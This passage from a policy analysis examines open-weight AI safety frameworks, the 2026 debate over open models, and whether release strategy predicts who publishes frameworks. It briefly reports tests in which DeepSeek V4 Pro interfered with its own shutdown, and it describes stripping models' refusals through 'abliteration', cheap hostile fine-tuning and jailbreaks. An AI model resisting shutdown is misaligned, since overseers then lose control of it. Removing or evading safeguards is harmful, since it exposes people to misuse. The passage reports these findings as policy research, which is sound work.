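Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but do not assign it a zone. On 14 August it looked like a yellow-zone model. Z.ai withheld the weights because it was worried about the model's cyber skills, let vetted partners test it first, and offered hosted access in the meantime, all of which the yellow zone allows.

Whether it was instead a red-zone model depends on the earlier framework's red line for cyberattacks. That framework came out in July, so Z.ai could have tested the model against that line and reported the result. Without such a report, CAISI's and Anthropic's findings show that the model has a serious ability to build exploits, but not that it crossed the line.

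On 28 August, anyone could download the model, and that kind of release belongs to the green zone. To justify it, Z.ai would have had to show that the risk was broadly acceptable even for a modified copy. Anthropic's altered version makes it hard to rely on the model's refusals to show this. Z.ai could still have argued that the model's attacking ability was too limited to matter much, or that the model's benefit to defenders made up for it, but it published no evidence for either argument.

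The framework may also have a loophole, because it lists staged release as a treatment for yellow-zone models and does not clearly require a model to reach green before the last stage. A developer could then move any yellow-zone model from partners to paying customers to full download just by waiting. If the framework required a model to meet the green standard before its weights were released, the earlier stages would serve as a test.

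### Borrowed red lines and no loss of control

The document refers readers to the earlier framework, which Z.ai did not co-write, for red lines on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and defines none of its own. Sharing red lines across several developers would let outsiders compare their decisions. But a reader of the November document alone cannot tell which result would stop GLM-5.3 or its successor.

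Tse and colleagues do not analyse loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. This choice makes sense for a supplement about open weights, but a developer still needs a rule for loss of control, because a risk can be serious without being worse for open models. The borrowed red lines provide part of that rule, and a model that crosses them is not cleared just because the analysis omits loss of control.

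The evidence may also be less one-sided than the omission suggests. In Concordia AI's own tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro interfered with its shutdown much more often without guardrails, and someone with the weights can leave those guardrails out. The results are weak evidence about real behaviour, but they suggest that hosted and open models may differ.

### Guidance or commitment?

The framework is non-binding guidance for open-weight developers in general. Tse and colleagues "recommend" steps and write that the document "does not offer definitive answers". They do not name anyone at Z.ai who must apply the zones, set a date for the company to start using them, or promise to publish a model's zone or the evidence for it. They also expect developers with different tolerances for risk to reach different conclusions about the same model.

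The document, which has "framework" in its title and appeared 21 months after the deadline, therefore does not fulfill the promise Z.ai made in Seoul. It contains much of the necessary material, including a way to set thresholds and a response to crossing them, but it lacks a statement that Z.ai will follow it, with the company's own tests and limits filled in. That addition could be short, and the guidance already reflects most of the expertise needed to write it.

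Z.ai helped write stricter standards than those in DeepSeek's December policy, which came a few weeks later, but only DeepSeek adopted its standards as its own rules, so outsiders can hold it to them. If Z.ai had adopted lower thresholds for its own releases, that would have been evidence against the prediction that open-weight developers choose thresholds that are hard to cross. Z.ai has delayed an open release by two weeks, but it has not said what would make it cancel one.

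## Do safety frameworks favour companies that sell hosted access?

Z.ai's November guidance starts from the premise that nobody can monitor or recall released weights. Most published safety frameworks come from companies that keep their best models on their own servers, and some supporters of open weights suspect that safety rules protect those companies from cheaper open rivals. In the second half of 2026, the largest AI companies argued about this in public.

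### The letter, the reply and the essay

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) reported that both companies were warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up shielding the largest companies from competition.

Two days later, 25 companies published an open letter defending open weights, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) explains that the debut of the Chinese model Kimi K3 prompted the letter. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent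 American limits on open models. He considers the fear of such limits reasonable because the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5.

In Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, and argue that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe" because outsiders may be unable to detect how such models fail.

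Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He disputed the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and to exempt weaker ones.

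In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg argues that the greatest danger is a small group controlling the most powerful AI. He favours distributing capabilities so widely that people can check one another, and writes that the "long term answer isn't to withhold capabilities". He also warns that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign developers get ahead.

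These texts are mostly about law. Neither the signatories nor Zuckerberg attack safety frameworks as such, and Zuckerberg announces that Meta's independent directors will approve the company's safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. The charge that frameworks favour hosted access extends a dispute about regulation to documents that companies write for themselves. It combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

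- **Frameworks were designed around controls that only hosting companies have.** Anyone can check this against the safeguards the frameworks list.
- **Frameworks impose larger losses on open-weight companies.** To show this, someone would have to compare what similar companies lost when a framework delayed or prevented a release.
- **Companies that sell hosted access promote frameworks for that reason.** This is a claim about motive. Internal documents would be the best evidence, followed by a pattern of supporting rules that burden rivals and opposing equally useful ones that burden the company itself.

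### Controls that only a host has

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of the first safety framework, is a good place to check the claim about design. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The table lists the protections Anthropic plans for such models.

| Anthropic's protection | What remains once others have the weights |
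|---|---|
| Classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges) | Users can leave them out |
| Exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users only | Nobody checks who runs a private copy |
| Red-teaming and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding weaknesses | Developers can still find weaknesses, but can repair them only in new versions |
| Threat intelligence about attempts to get around safeguards | Public attempts remain visible, private ones do not |
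| Security against theft of the weights | It no longer serves any purpose |

Most of these protections depend on hosting. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported their accounts.

Anthropic makes the same assumption in its recommendations for the whole industry. It asks developers to show that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through "product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Downloading published weights involves neither, so the recommendation would not cover open release if read literally. A more sensible reading would cover it, but the developer of a dangerous open model would then find the recommendation very hard to satisfy,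 because it publishes the weights it is supposed to protect from theft.

The claim about design is therefore largely true of the safeguards but less true of the rule behind them. Anthropic asks for a strong argument that the risk is low and gives developers some freedom in how they make it. An open-weight developer could base this argument on filtered training data and tests of retrained copies. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which could let a developer leave out a model's dangerous abilities.

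Reliance on hosted controls also does not show that companies intend to exclude open models. Meta's 2025 framework, too, listed mostly safeguards suited to hosting, although Meta was then publishing the weights of its best models. A simpler explanation is that companies list the controls they know how to use.

### Who loses more?

The cost argument explains why a threshold could hurt an open-weight company more, but there is little direct evidence of how much the company would lose. The only known effects on open releases are delays of a few weeks, and no company has publicly cancelled an open release because of its framework.

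Zuckerberg argues that a lead of two months is "incredibly valuable" because competitors copy innovations within months, which is a reason to take even short delays seriously. His argument also applies to hosted models, perhaps more strongly, because a delay could cause the companies that lead the field to lose that position. For most open-weight developers, the relevant lead is over other open models.

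Companies that did not build the model bear part of the loss. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. If a framework keeps the weights private, these companies lose a product and their customers lose a cheap option. That helps explain why so many cloud, chip and software companies signed the July letter. It would give a developer a reason to avoid writing a framework only if the developer depends on those companies to spread its models.

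Hosting companies also lose business because of thresholds. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gives only vetted organisations early access to its cyber models, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic therefore gives up sales to everyone else. Its safeguards can also drive legitimate users away, as they did when Hugging Face was investigating the July break-in. A hosting company can often reduce such losses by adjusting a filter or admitting another customer. An open-weight company that has withheld its weights has no comparable adjustment that preserves the open release.

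An unequal burden may also be fair if it reflects unequal risk. Amodei and the signatories agree that a developer cannot withdraw or control weights it has published. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models modified to remove their refusals.

But this defence applies only to burdens that reduce risk. Requiring expensive theft protection for weights that a company is about to publish, for instance, would be pointless, and Google's framework already lets the company waive it.

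It also requires an accurate measure of the risk from hosted models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own retraining service, using ten hostile examples and spending less than 20 cents. A hosting company can inspect the examples its customers submit and close their accounts, so the two kinds of release are still not equally risky. However, a framework that requires tests of retrained open models should require similar tests of any retraining service.

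Some differences in safety have little to do with openness. The Manhattan Institute describes a 2025 evaluation by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. But OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted attempts to hijack an AI agent at least as well as every DeepSeek model. The developer's safety work evidently matters, although neither test measured how models behave after hostile retraining.

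### The question of motive

The argument for a commercial motive is mainly about timing. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, researcher Kristy Loke finds it "very suspicious" that American companies called for slower development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them on price. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". The leading developers have also asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, including Chinese companies that train models on the developers' outputs.

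Both critics think the safety concerns are at least partly sincere. Loke believes that the companies have both "safety concerns" and "commercial anxiety", and von Thun considers many of their views "very genuinely held". The law firm Mishcon de Reya also finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but notes that restricted access may favour large AI companies.

Anthropic's record contains evidence on both sides. It published its first framework in 2023, well before Chinese open-weight models became a serious commercial threat. In July 2026, Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, a measure that would have helped Anthropic more directly than any framework. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said it would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

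Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Both would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, whether or not they publish their weights. These proposals may follow from his fear of authoritarian military power, as he says, but they would also help Anthropic's business.

Anthropic has supported rules that would burden itself. It endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Anthropic's choice is some evidence of sincerity, though a cynic could answer that a rich company can afford the tests more easily than its smaller rivals. Exempting less capable models, as Amodei proposes, would weaken that objection.

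OpenAI's behaviour is less consistent with hostility to open weights. It warned policymakers about them, but it has also released open models of its own and signed the July letter within days of the Axios report. A spokesperson told Axios, "Advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness."

The companies defending open weights also have commercial interests. The State of AI notes that NVIDIA sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and that Microsoft earns money from hosting both open and closed models. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) suggests that Meta may have returned to open release partly to regain momentum after falling behind, and that open release gives the company an argument for government support. Kai-Fu Lee, who remarked that Anthropic's absence from the letter was more interesting than the signatures,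 founded 01.AI, which develops open models. 01.AI promised a safety framework in Seoul but had not published one by the end of 2025. Dismissing arguments because of financial interest would therefore exclude most of this debate.

The list of signatories also counts against the idea that closed companies use frameworks against open-weight competitors. Nine of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments signed the letter. Seven of the nine (Amazon, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI) have published frameworks, while IBM and Mistral have not. So a company can defend open weights and also publish a framework. But doing both is easier for Google and OpenAI, which keep their strongest models on their own servers, and for Cohere and NVIDIA, whose frameworks contain no capability thresholds.

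The mandatory testing Amodei proposes would be better evidence of Anthropic's motives than his posts are. If an open model passed the same tests as Claude and Anthropic still lobbied against its release, the case that its opposition is commercially motivated would be much stronger.

### When restrictions make people less safe

The signatories' best argument for open weights is that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and practise responding to attacks. In Zuckerberg's thought experiment, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the same skills, people would use them to secure their systems.

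Hugging Face's experience supports the argument, although vetted access would have been enough if a provider had already approved the company. But a provider that approves users one at a time will not always know who will be attacked.

Defence is much harder in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas protecting a population would take years even at best. Zuckerberg replies that people have long been able to make harmful compounds but rarely have. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and adjust the strategy if harmful cases appear.

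Waiting for evidence of harm is a reasonable policy for a hosted model, since the developer can tighten its safeguards after the first bad case. With open weights, the same evidence would come after people had downloaded the model. Zuckerberg's approach therefore also needs a safeguard for biology, such as a test that a model must pass before its weights are released. His plan for directors to approve release criteria could include such a safeguard.

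Openness also allows outside scrutiny. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a serious problem for research, because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that she doubts this justifies publishing models with their refusals removed. A developer could give researchers the weights under contract, but it would then choose who examines its models.

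Restrictions may also move risk elsewhere. Gomes argues that if governments limit open weights without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people get around bans, but neither involves a developer that withheld its weights. When a developer does so, users will probably download a model from a less careful developer instead. The safety gained from one company's restraint then depends on how much weaker the other available models are.

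Zuckerberg's most radical objection is that the worst outcome would be companies training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". A framework that restricted only releases would permit this, and a failed safety test could give a company an excuse for it. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this objection. It requires the company's risk reports to cover some models used only internally, including any that do large-scale research without supervision. For the most capable models, it recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not evade.

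Most of these arguments are stronger against a general ban than against a threshold that holds back a particular model. The Manhattan Institute proposes combining thresholds with openness by requiring companies that want the antitrust protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

### Promises that depend on competitors

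Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next threshold. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Some commitments in Anthropic's current policy depend on what other companies do. The two that can require a delay apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic would count a model as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI appeared to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

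| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
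| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A rival's open release could remove both promises to delay. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model, believes it is eight months ahead, and postpones the release to improve its safeguards. Three months later, a rival publishes the weights of a similar model. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so the first promise lapses. The second applies only if the rival can show that the risk is contained, even for copies that anyone can retrain. Anthropic could still delay, and its policy says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it would no longer have promised to delay.

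A rival's hosted model could end Anthropic's lead in the same way, and would probably do so first, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. But the rival could later strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model, and one of Anthropic's promises might then apply again. Published weights stay available, so an open release could suspend the promises for much longer.

An open release could also affect decisions about less capable models. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body,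 must approve the report. These conditions make the exception visible but don't limit how much risk Anthropic may accept.

Zuckerberg reasons similarly. He accepts that taking more time over new risks may be wise when American companies are more than a few months ahead, but thinks even a month's delay could be harmful when the race is close. So although the two companies are on opposite sides of the July letter, the reasoning of both makes caution easier to justify for a developer with a comfortable lead.

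Such clauses make a framework less of a burden for hosting companies, which can relax their commitments when a less cautious rival catches up. Open-weight companies can write them too, and DeepSeek's tiers have a similar effect because they shift with the strength of other companies' models. The clauses also give Anthropic a reason to seek binding rules for its rivals. If all of them had to contain the risks of their most capable models, Anthropic could keep its stricter promises without falling behind, and open-weight developers would face limits they could not remove by rewriting a framework.

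## Does release strategy predict who publishes?

If thresholds deter open-weight developers, those developers should be less likely to have published a safety framework. The companies examined so far are too biased a sample to test this, because several of them attracted attention by publishing late or not at all. The twenty Seoul signatories are a fairer sample, because they all made the same promise and METR recorded which ones kept it.

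### Coding the twenty companies

This comparison counts a company as open-weight if, at the end of February 2025, anyone could download the weights of the most capable language model it had built and released itself. A model still counts if its licence bars commercial use, because a developer loses control of downloaded copies regardless of the licence. Weights that a company supplies only to customers under contract do not count.

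A company counts as having published if its framework appears in METR's March 2025 comparison. METR does not sort companies by how they release models, so the model names and the open or closed labels below were added for this report, based on how each company distributed its models at the time.

| Company | Its most capable model | Downloadable weights | Framework by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
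| Cohere | Command R+ | Yes, non-commercial licence | Yes, no capability thresholds |
| G42 | Jais 70B | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Granite 3.2 | Yes | No |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-Text-01 | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 24.11 | Yes, research licence | No |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | Yes | Yes, no capability thresholds |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon 3 | Yes | No |
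| 01.AI | Yi-Lightning | No | No |
| Amazon | Nova Pro | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | No | Yes |
| Inflection | Inflection 3.0 | No | No |
| Magic | LTM-2-mini | No | Yes |
| Naver | HyperCLOVA X | No | Yes, no capability thresholds |
| OpenAI | o1 | No | Yes |
| Samsung | Gauss2 | No | No |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | Yes, draft |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-4-Plus | No | No |

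By this rule, five of the nine open-weight companies had published (56%), almost the same share as among the other companies (seven of eleven, or 64%).

The codes for three companies may surprise readers. In February 2025, Zhipu and 01.AI each kept their best model on their own servers and released the weights of smaller or older ones, although both companies were known for open models and MLex described 01.AI as a specialist in them. Microsoft is the reverse case. Its customers mostly used hosted models built by OpenAI, but the best model Microsoft had built and released itself was Phi-4, a small open-weight model.

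### How much depends on three companies

A reader could reasonably classify these companies by reputation instead, counting Zhipu and 01.AI as open-weight and Microsoft as hosted. Under that classification, four of the ten open-weight companies have published a safety framework, compared with eight of the other ten.

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if release mode made no difference. There are 125,970 ways to pick twelve publishers from twenty companies. In 10,695 of them, four or fewer of the ten open-weight companies are among the twelve. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the chance is 21,390 out of 125,970, or about 0.17. Researchers usually treat a pattern as more than luck only if this figure is below 0.05.

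| Coding | Open-weight companies that published | Other companies that published | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of its own (the rule above) | 5 of 9 | 7 of 11 | 1.00 |
| Same, but Zhipu open-weight | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Same, but Zhipu and 01.AI open-weight | 5 of 11 | 7 of 9 | 0.20 |
| By reputation | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.17 |
| By reputation, but Cohere hosted | 3 of 9 | 9 of 11 | 0.06 |
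| By reputation, before NVIDIA published | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.07 |
| By reputation, counting only frameworks with capability thresholds | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.07 |

The result therefore ranges from no relationship to a fairly strong one, depending on how one codes a handful of companies. It also depends on timing, because METR's early list still had NVIDIA among the companies without a framework. The same test a few weeks earlier would have shown a stronger pattern.

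Both codings are defensible. The stricter rule directly tests the argument that a threshold is a burden when it might block the release of a company's most important model. But a company that hosts its flagship this year may hope to release the weights of the next one, and the reputation coding allows for that. Nobody should choose between the two codings after seeing the results.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a published framework. Samsung, IBM and Inflection have all published material on AI safety, but METR does not count any of it as a framework for severe risks. If Samsung's and IBM's documents counted, six of nine open-weight companies and eight of eleven others would have published frameworks, and the difference between the groups would still be negligible.

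A company could publish a framework without fulfilling the whole commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen signatories shortly after the Paris summit and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of it. Those ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

### Open-weight companies that published

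Meta was not the only open-weight company to publish, but the documents behind a "yes" differ widely.

G42, an Emirati company, released the Jais models, which specialise in Arabic. Its framework is the hardest to reconcile with the cost argument. As METR quotes it, G42's biological threshold covers a model that could enable someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. This threshold does not depend on what rival models can do. G42 also set conditions for halting a release.

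The nonprofit SaferAI helped write G42's framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work or worked at SaferAI. A smaller developer can evidently get the expertise it lacks from outside. G42 may also have expected its models to stay far below the threshold for years, in which case the promise required little of it.

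Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, wrote its framework around the risks its customers face. It declined to cover radiological and nuclear weapons or autonomous AI, saying research into those dangers is still immature. The framework sets no capability threshold that could stop Cohere from publishing weights.

NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* assigns each model a risk level, the highest being MR5. An MR4 model needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from the business unit's leader. For an MR5 model, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve the assessment. The paper doesn't specify which findings would lead the leader or committee to refuse approval. METR reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA's framework contained conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment, which is when a company publishes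 weights.

Two of the five open-weight publishers made promises that hardly restrict an open release. Among the seven hosted publishers, only Naver lacks capability thresholds and only Magic lacks conditions for halting deployment. The groups are tiny, but the difference is in the direction expected from the cost argument.

### Hosted companies that did not

Inflection AI, the American start-up behind the chatbot Pi, had a safety policy before most of its competitors. *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) promised that the company would not launch a model that failed its internal tests. It described an independent safety team that could delay a launch, round-the-clock monitoring of users, and an investigation of biosecurity risks. It did not define a dangerous level of capability, so it would not have met the Seoul commitment, but it was a good start on a framework.

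In March 2024, Microsoft licensed Inflection's models and hired much of its staff, including two co-founders. Inflection signed in Seoul two months later under a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to business customers. *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise* (White, 2024) announced a system built on the Inflection 3.0 model. In Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), White says the company will not join the race to build systems with half a million processors or more, and calls the pursuit of AGI "a distraction for us".

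Some of Inflection's customers also run its models on their own premises. White mentions a wealth-management firm that cannot let its data leave its network. Inflection knows who these customers are but presumably cannot see how they use the models, so its release strategy falls between hosting and open weights. The loss of its staff and a change of business explain its silence better than its release strategy does.

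In *AI Ethics*, Samsung says it fulfilled its commitments under the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", partly by announcing a safety framework in February 2025. But Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* covers only on-device AI. It describes tests for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, simulated attacks, and records of training data. If a test goes badly, the developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one. The document sets no capability threshold, does not discuss catastrophic harm and does not specify when Samsung would cancel a release. These priorities may be sensible for a maker of consumer electronics, and they have nothing to do with open weights.

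### What else could explain the pattern

Under the stricter rule, home country predicts publication better than release mode does. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published by March 2025, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. If country made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.06 by Fisher's test. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published, but adds that the problem is not specific to Chinese companies.

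Dividing each group by country leaves little for release mode to explain.

| | Open-weight companies that published | Other companies that published |
|---|---|---|
| American | 3 of 4 | 6 of 7 |
| From elsewhere | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |

With the reputation coding, open-weight companies do worse in both rows (2 of 3 against 7 of 8, and 2 of 7 against 1 of 2), but either comparison could reverse if one company had decided differently. Country is not a cause in itself either, but may be a proxy for earlier government pressure, closer contact with the organisations that invented frameworks, or different domestic rules.

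Two pairs of developers share both a country and a release strategy. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both in Abu Dhabi and released open models, but only G42 published a safety framework. Naver and Samsung are both South Korean and kept their best models closed, but only Naver published a framework that METR counts. Something other than country and openness made the difference in each pair.

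Company size alone doesn't explain who published a safety framework. Large companies have more lawyers and safety staff to write one, but IBM and Samsung did not publish, while the start-ups Magic and Cohere did.

Distance from the frontier is harder to rule out as an explanation for who publishes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had some of the strongest models in February 2025, and all three hosted those models and published safety frameworks. They had more reason to worry about capability thresholds because their models would reach those thresholds first. A company well behind could think the question was not yet urgent.

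Being behind also affects release strategy. A company without the best model has trouble charging a high price, so it may give the weights away to win users and credibility, as several Chinese labs did. Meta withheld the weights of its flagship when it had a model close to the frontier. If weaker companies are both more likely to release weights and less likely to write frameworks, open release and missing frameworks will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

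Twenty companies are too few to separate release strategy from the companies' other traits. Four traits with two values each (open or hosted, large or small, American or not, near the frontier or behind) produce sixteen combinations, and a researcher would want several companies in each. Some combinations are empty, and others contain only companies that behaved alike. For instance, no Chinese signatory published a framework, so comparing the open-weight and hosted ones can't show whether release strategy predicts publication.

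The test also could not detect a moderate effect. With ten companies in each group and twelve publishers in total, the p-value would fall below 0.05 only if the publishers split at least as unevenly as three to nine. Even if open release makes companies somewhat less willing to publish, a sample this small would probably show no clear difference.

### Are the frameworks of open-weight companies worse?

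Companies that did publish can also be compared by how their frameworks scored. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and monitoring, so a framework built around hosted access should have its clearest advantage there.

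The table adds the safety-framework grades that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. The institute's reviewers did not grade seven of the twelve companies.

| Company | Release of best model, February 2025 | Overall score | Risk treatment | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hosted | 34% | 41% | B- |
| OpenAI | Hosted | 33% | 38% | C+ |
| G42 | Open-weight | 24% | 24% | – |
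| Meta | Open-weight | 21% | 20% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Hosted | 20% | 27% | C |
| Amazon | Hosted | 18% | 23% | – |
| Microsoft | Open-weight | 18% | 28% | – |
| NVIDIA | Open-weight | 16% | 14% | – |
| xAI | Hosted | 16% | 5% | D |
| Magic | Not generally available | 11% | 8% | – |
| Naver | Hosted | 10% | 8% | – |
| Cohere | Open-weight | 8% | 12% | – |

The median score is 18% for both the five companies with open-weight models and the seven with closed models. The closed group's average is slightly higher, at 20% against 17%, but it falls to 15% without Anthropic and OpenAI.

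Meta scored higher than five of the seven companies with closed models, and its 41% for describing how a catastrophe could come about was the highest of the twelve companies. NVIDIA tied with xAI overall and beat Magic and Naver. Companies that host their models can apply strong safeguards, but they don't always commit to them. xAI, Magic and Naver did not release their best weights, yet all three scored below NVIDIA's low 14% on risk treatment.

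The scores have limits that matter for this comparison. SaferAI graded G42's framework after helping to write it, which the study discloses. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could set a threshold far too high and still score well, so Meta's good result is compatible with the suspicion that it chose thresholds it was unlikely to reach. The scores also cover what companies wrote, not what they did. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft before finalising the framework in August 2025, and that Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability.

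The institute's grades appear to show a stronger link with openness, but the low grades mostly reflect the fact that the frameworks were missing. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks, and DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. All four are known for open weights, while all five companies with better grades, including Meta, hosted their flagship models by then. None of the four had published a framework when the reviewers graded them.

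The overall grades, which cover matters such as testing, governance and current harms, divide less neatly. xAI received an F, below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Of the three companies that failed, one was American, one Chinese and one European.

The two assessments are also not fully independent, because the institute's reviewers worked from SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just above Google DeepMind because Meta's wording was more explicit, while Google relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The institute put Google ahead, but its reviewers used their own discretion in weighing the evidence, and they reviewed it a year later, after both companies had revised their frameworks.

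### The four predictions

If the cost argument is right, open-weight companies should take longer to publish than similar companies with hosted models. The evidence from the signatories neither confirms nor refutes this. The difference disappears under the stricter coding, and the few pairs of similar companies suggest other causes, but a sizeable effect is still possible under the reputation coding.

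The prediction was that a company that releases both open-weight and hosted models would accept firmer commitments for the hosted ones. Most of the evidence here goes against it. OpenAI held gpt-oss to the same "High" threshold as its hosted models and tested it more harshly. Meta's 2026 framework also sets a harder test for open releases, and DeepSeek requires separate approval before it publishes weights. Google fits the prediction better, as it has reported far more about the dangerous capabilities of its hosted Gemini models than about those of its open-weight Gemma models, and it allows itself to waive theft protection for open weights. Meta partly fits too, since its thresholds became easier to cross once its flagship was closed, but its promise to stop development weakened at the same time.

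This prediction may have been badly framed, because a company that expects outsiders to attack its open models has reasons both to write stricter rules for them and to avoid doing so. Stricter rules for open weights are consistent with the idea that thresholds burden open release more, but they count against the further claim that companies respond by keeping their promises vague.

If open release kept companies from publishing frameworks, a company that closed its flagship model should then have published one. Zhipu is the best test. From the launch of GLM-4 in January 2024 until at least April 2025, it kept its strongest model on its own servers. During that period it signed the Seoul commitments and missed the deadline for publishing a framework. This suggests that open release was not the reason, although Zhipu may have wanted to keep the option of releasing its flagship weights, and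 it did later return to doing so. 01.AI had also closed its best model and published no framework, but it had only just signed the commitments. Alibaba closed its flagship too recently to provide much evidence, and Meta already had a framework when it released Muse Spark as a closed model.

The best-supported prediction is about wording: open-weight companies that publish frameworks will choose thresholds that are hard to cross or that move with other companies' models. Meta did so in 2025, and DeepSeek's tiers rise whenever a rival releases a stronger model. Cohere and NVIDIA went further and set no capability thresholds. G42's fixed biological threshold is a clear exception.

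Even this pattern is not unique to open weights. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and some of Anthropic's strongest promises lapse when a rival catches up. Naver published a framework without thresholds even though its best model was closed. A company can have many reasons to avoid a fixed limit besides fear of losing an open release.
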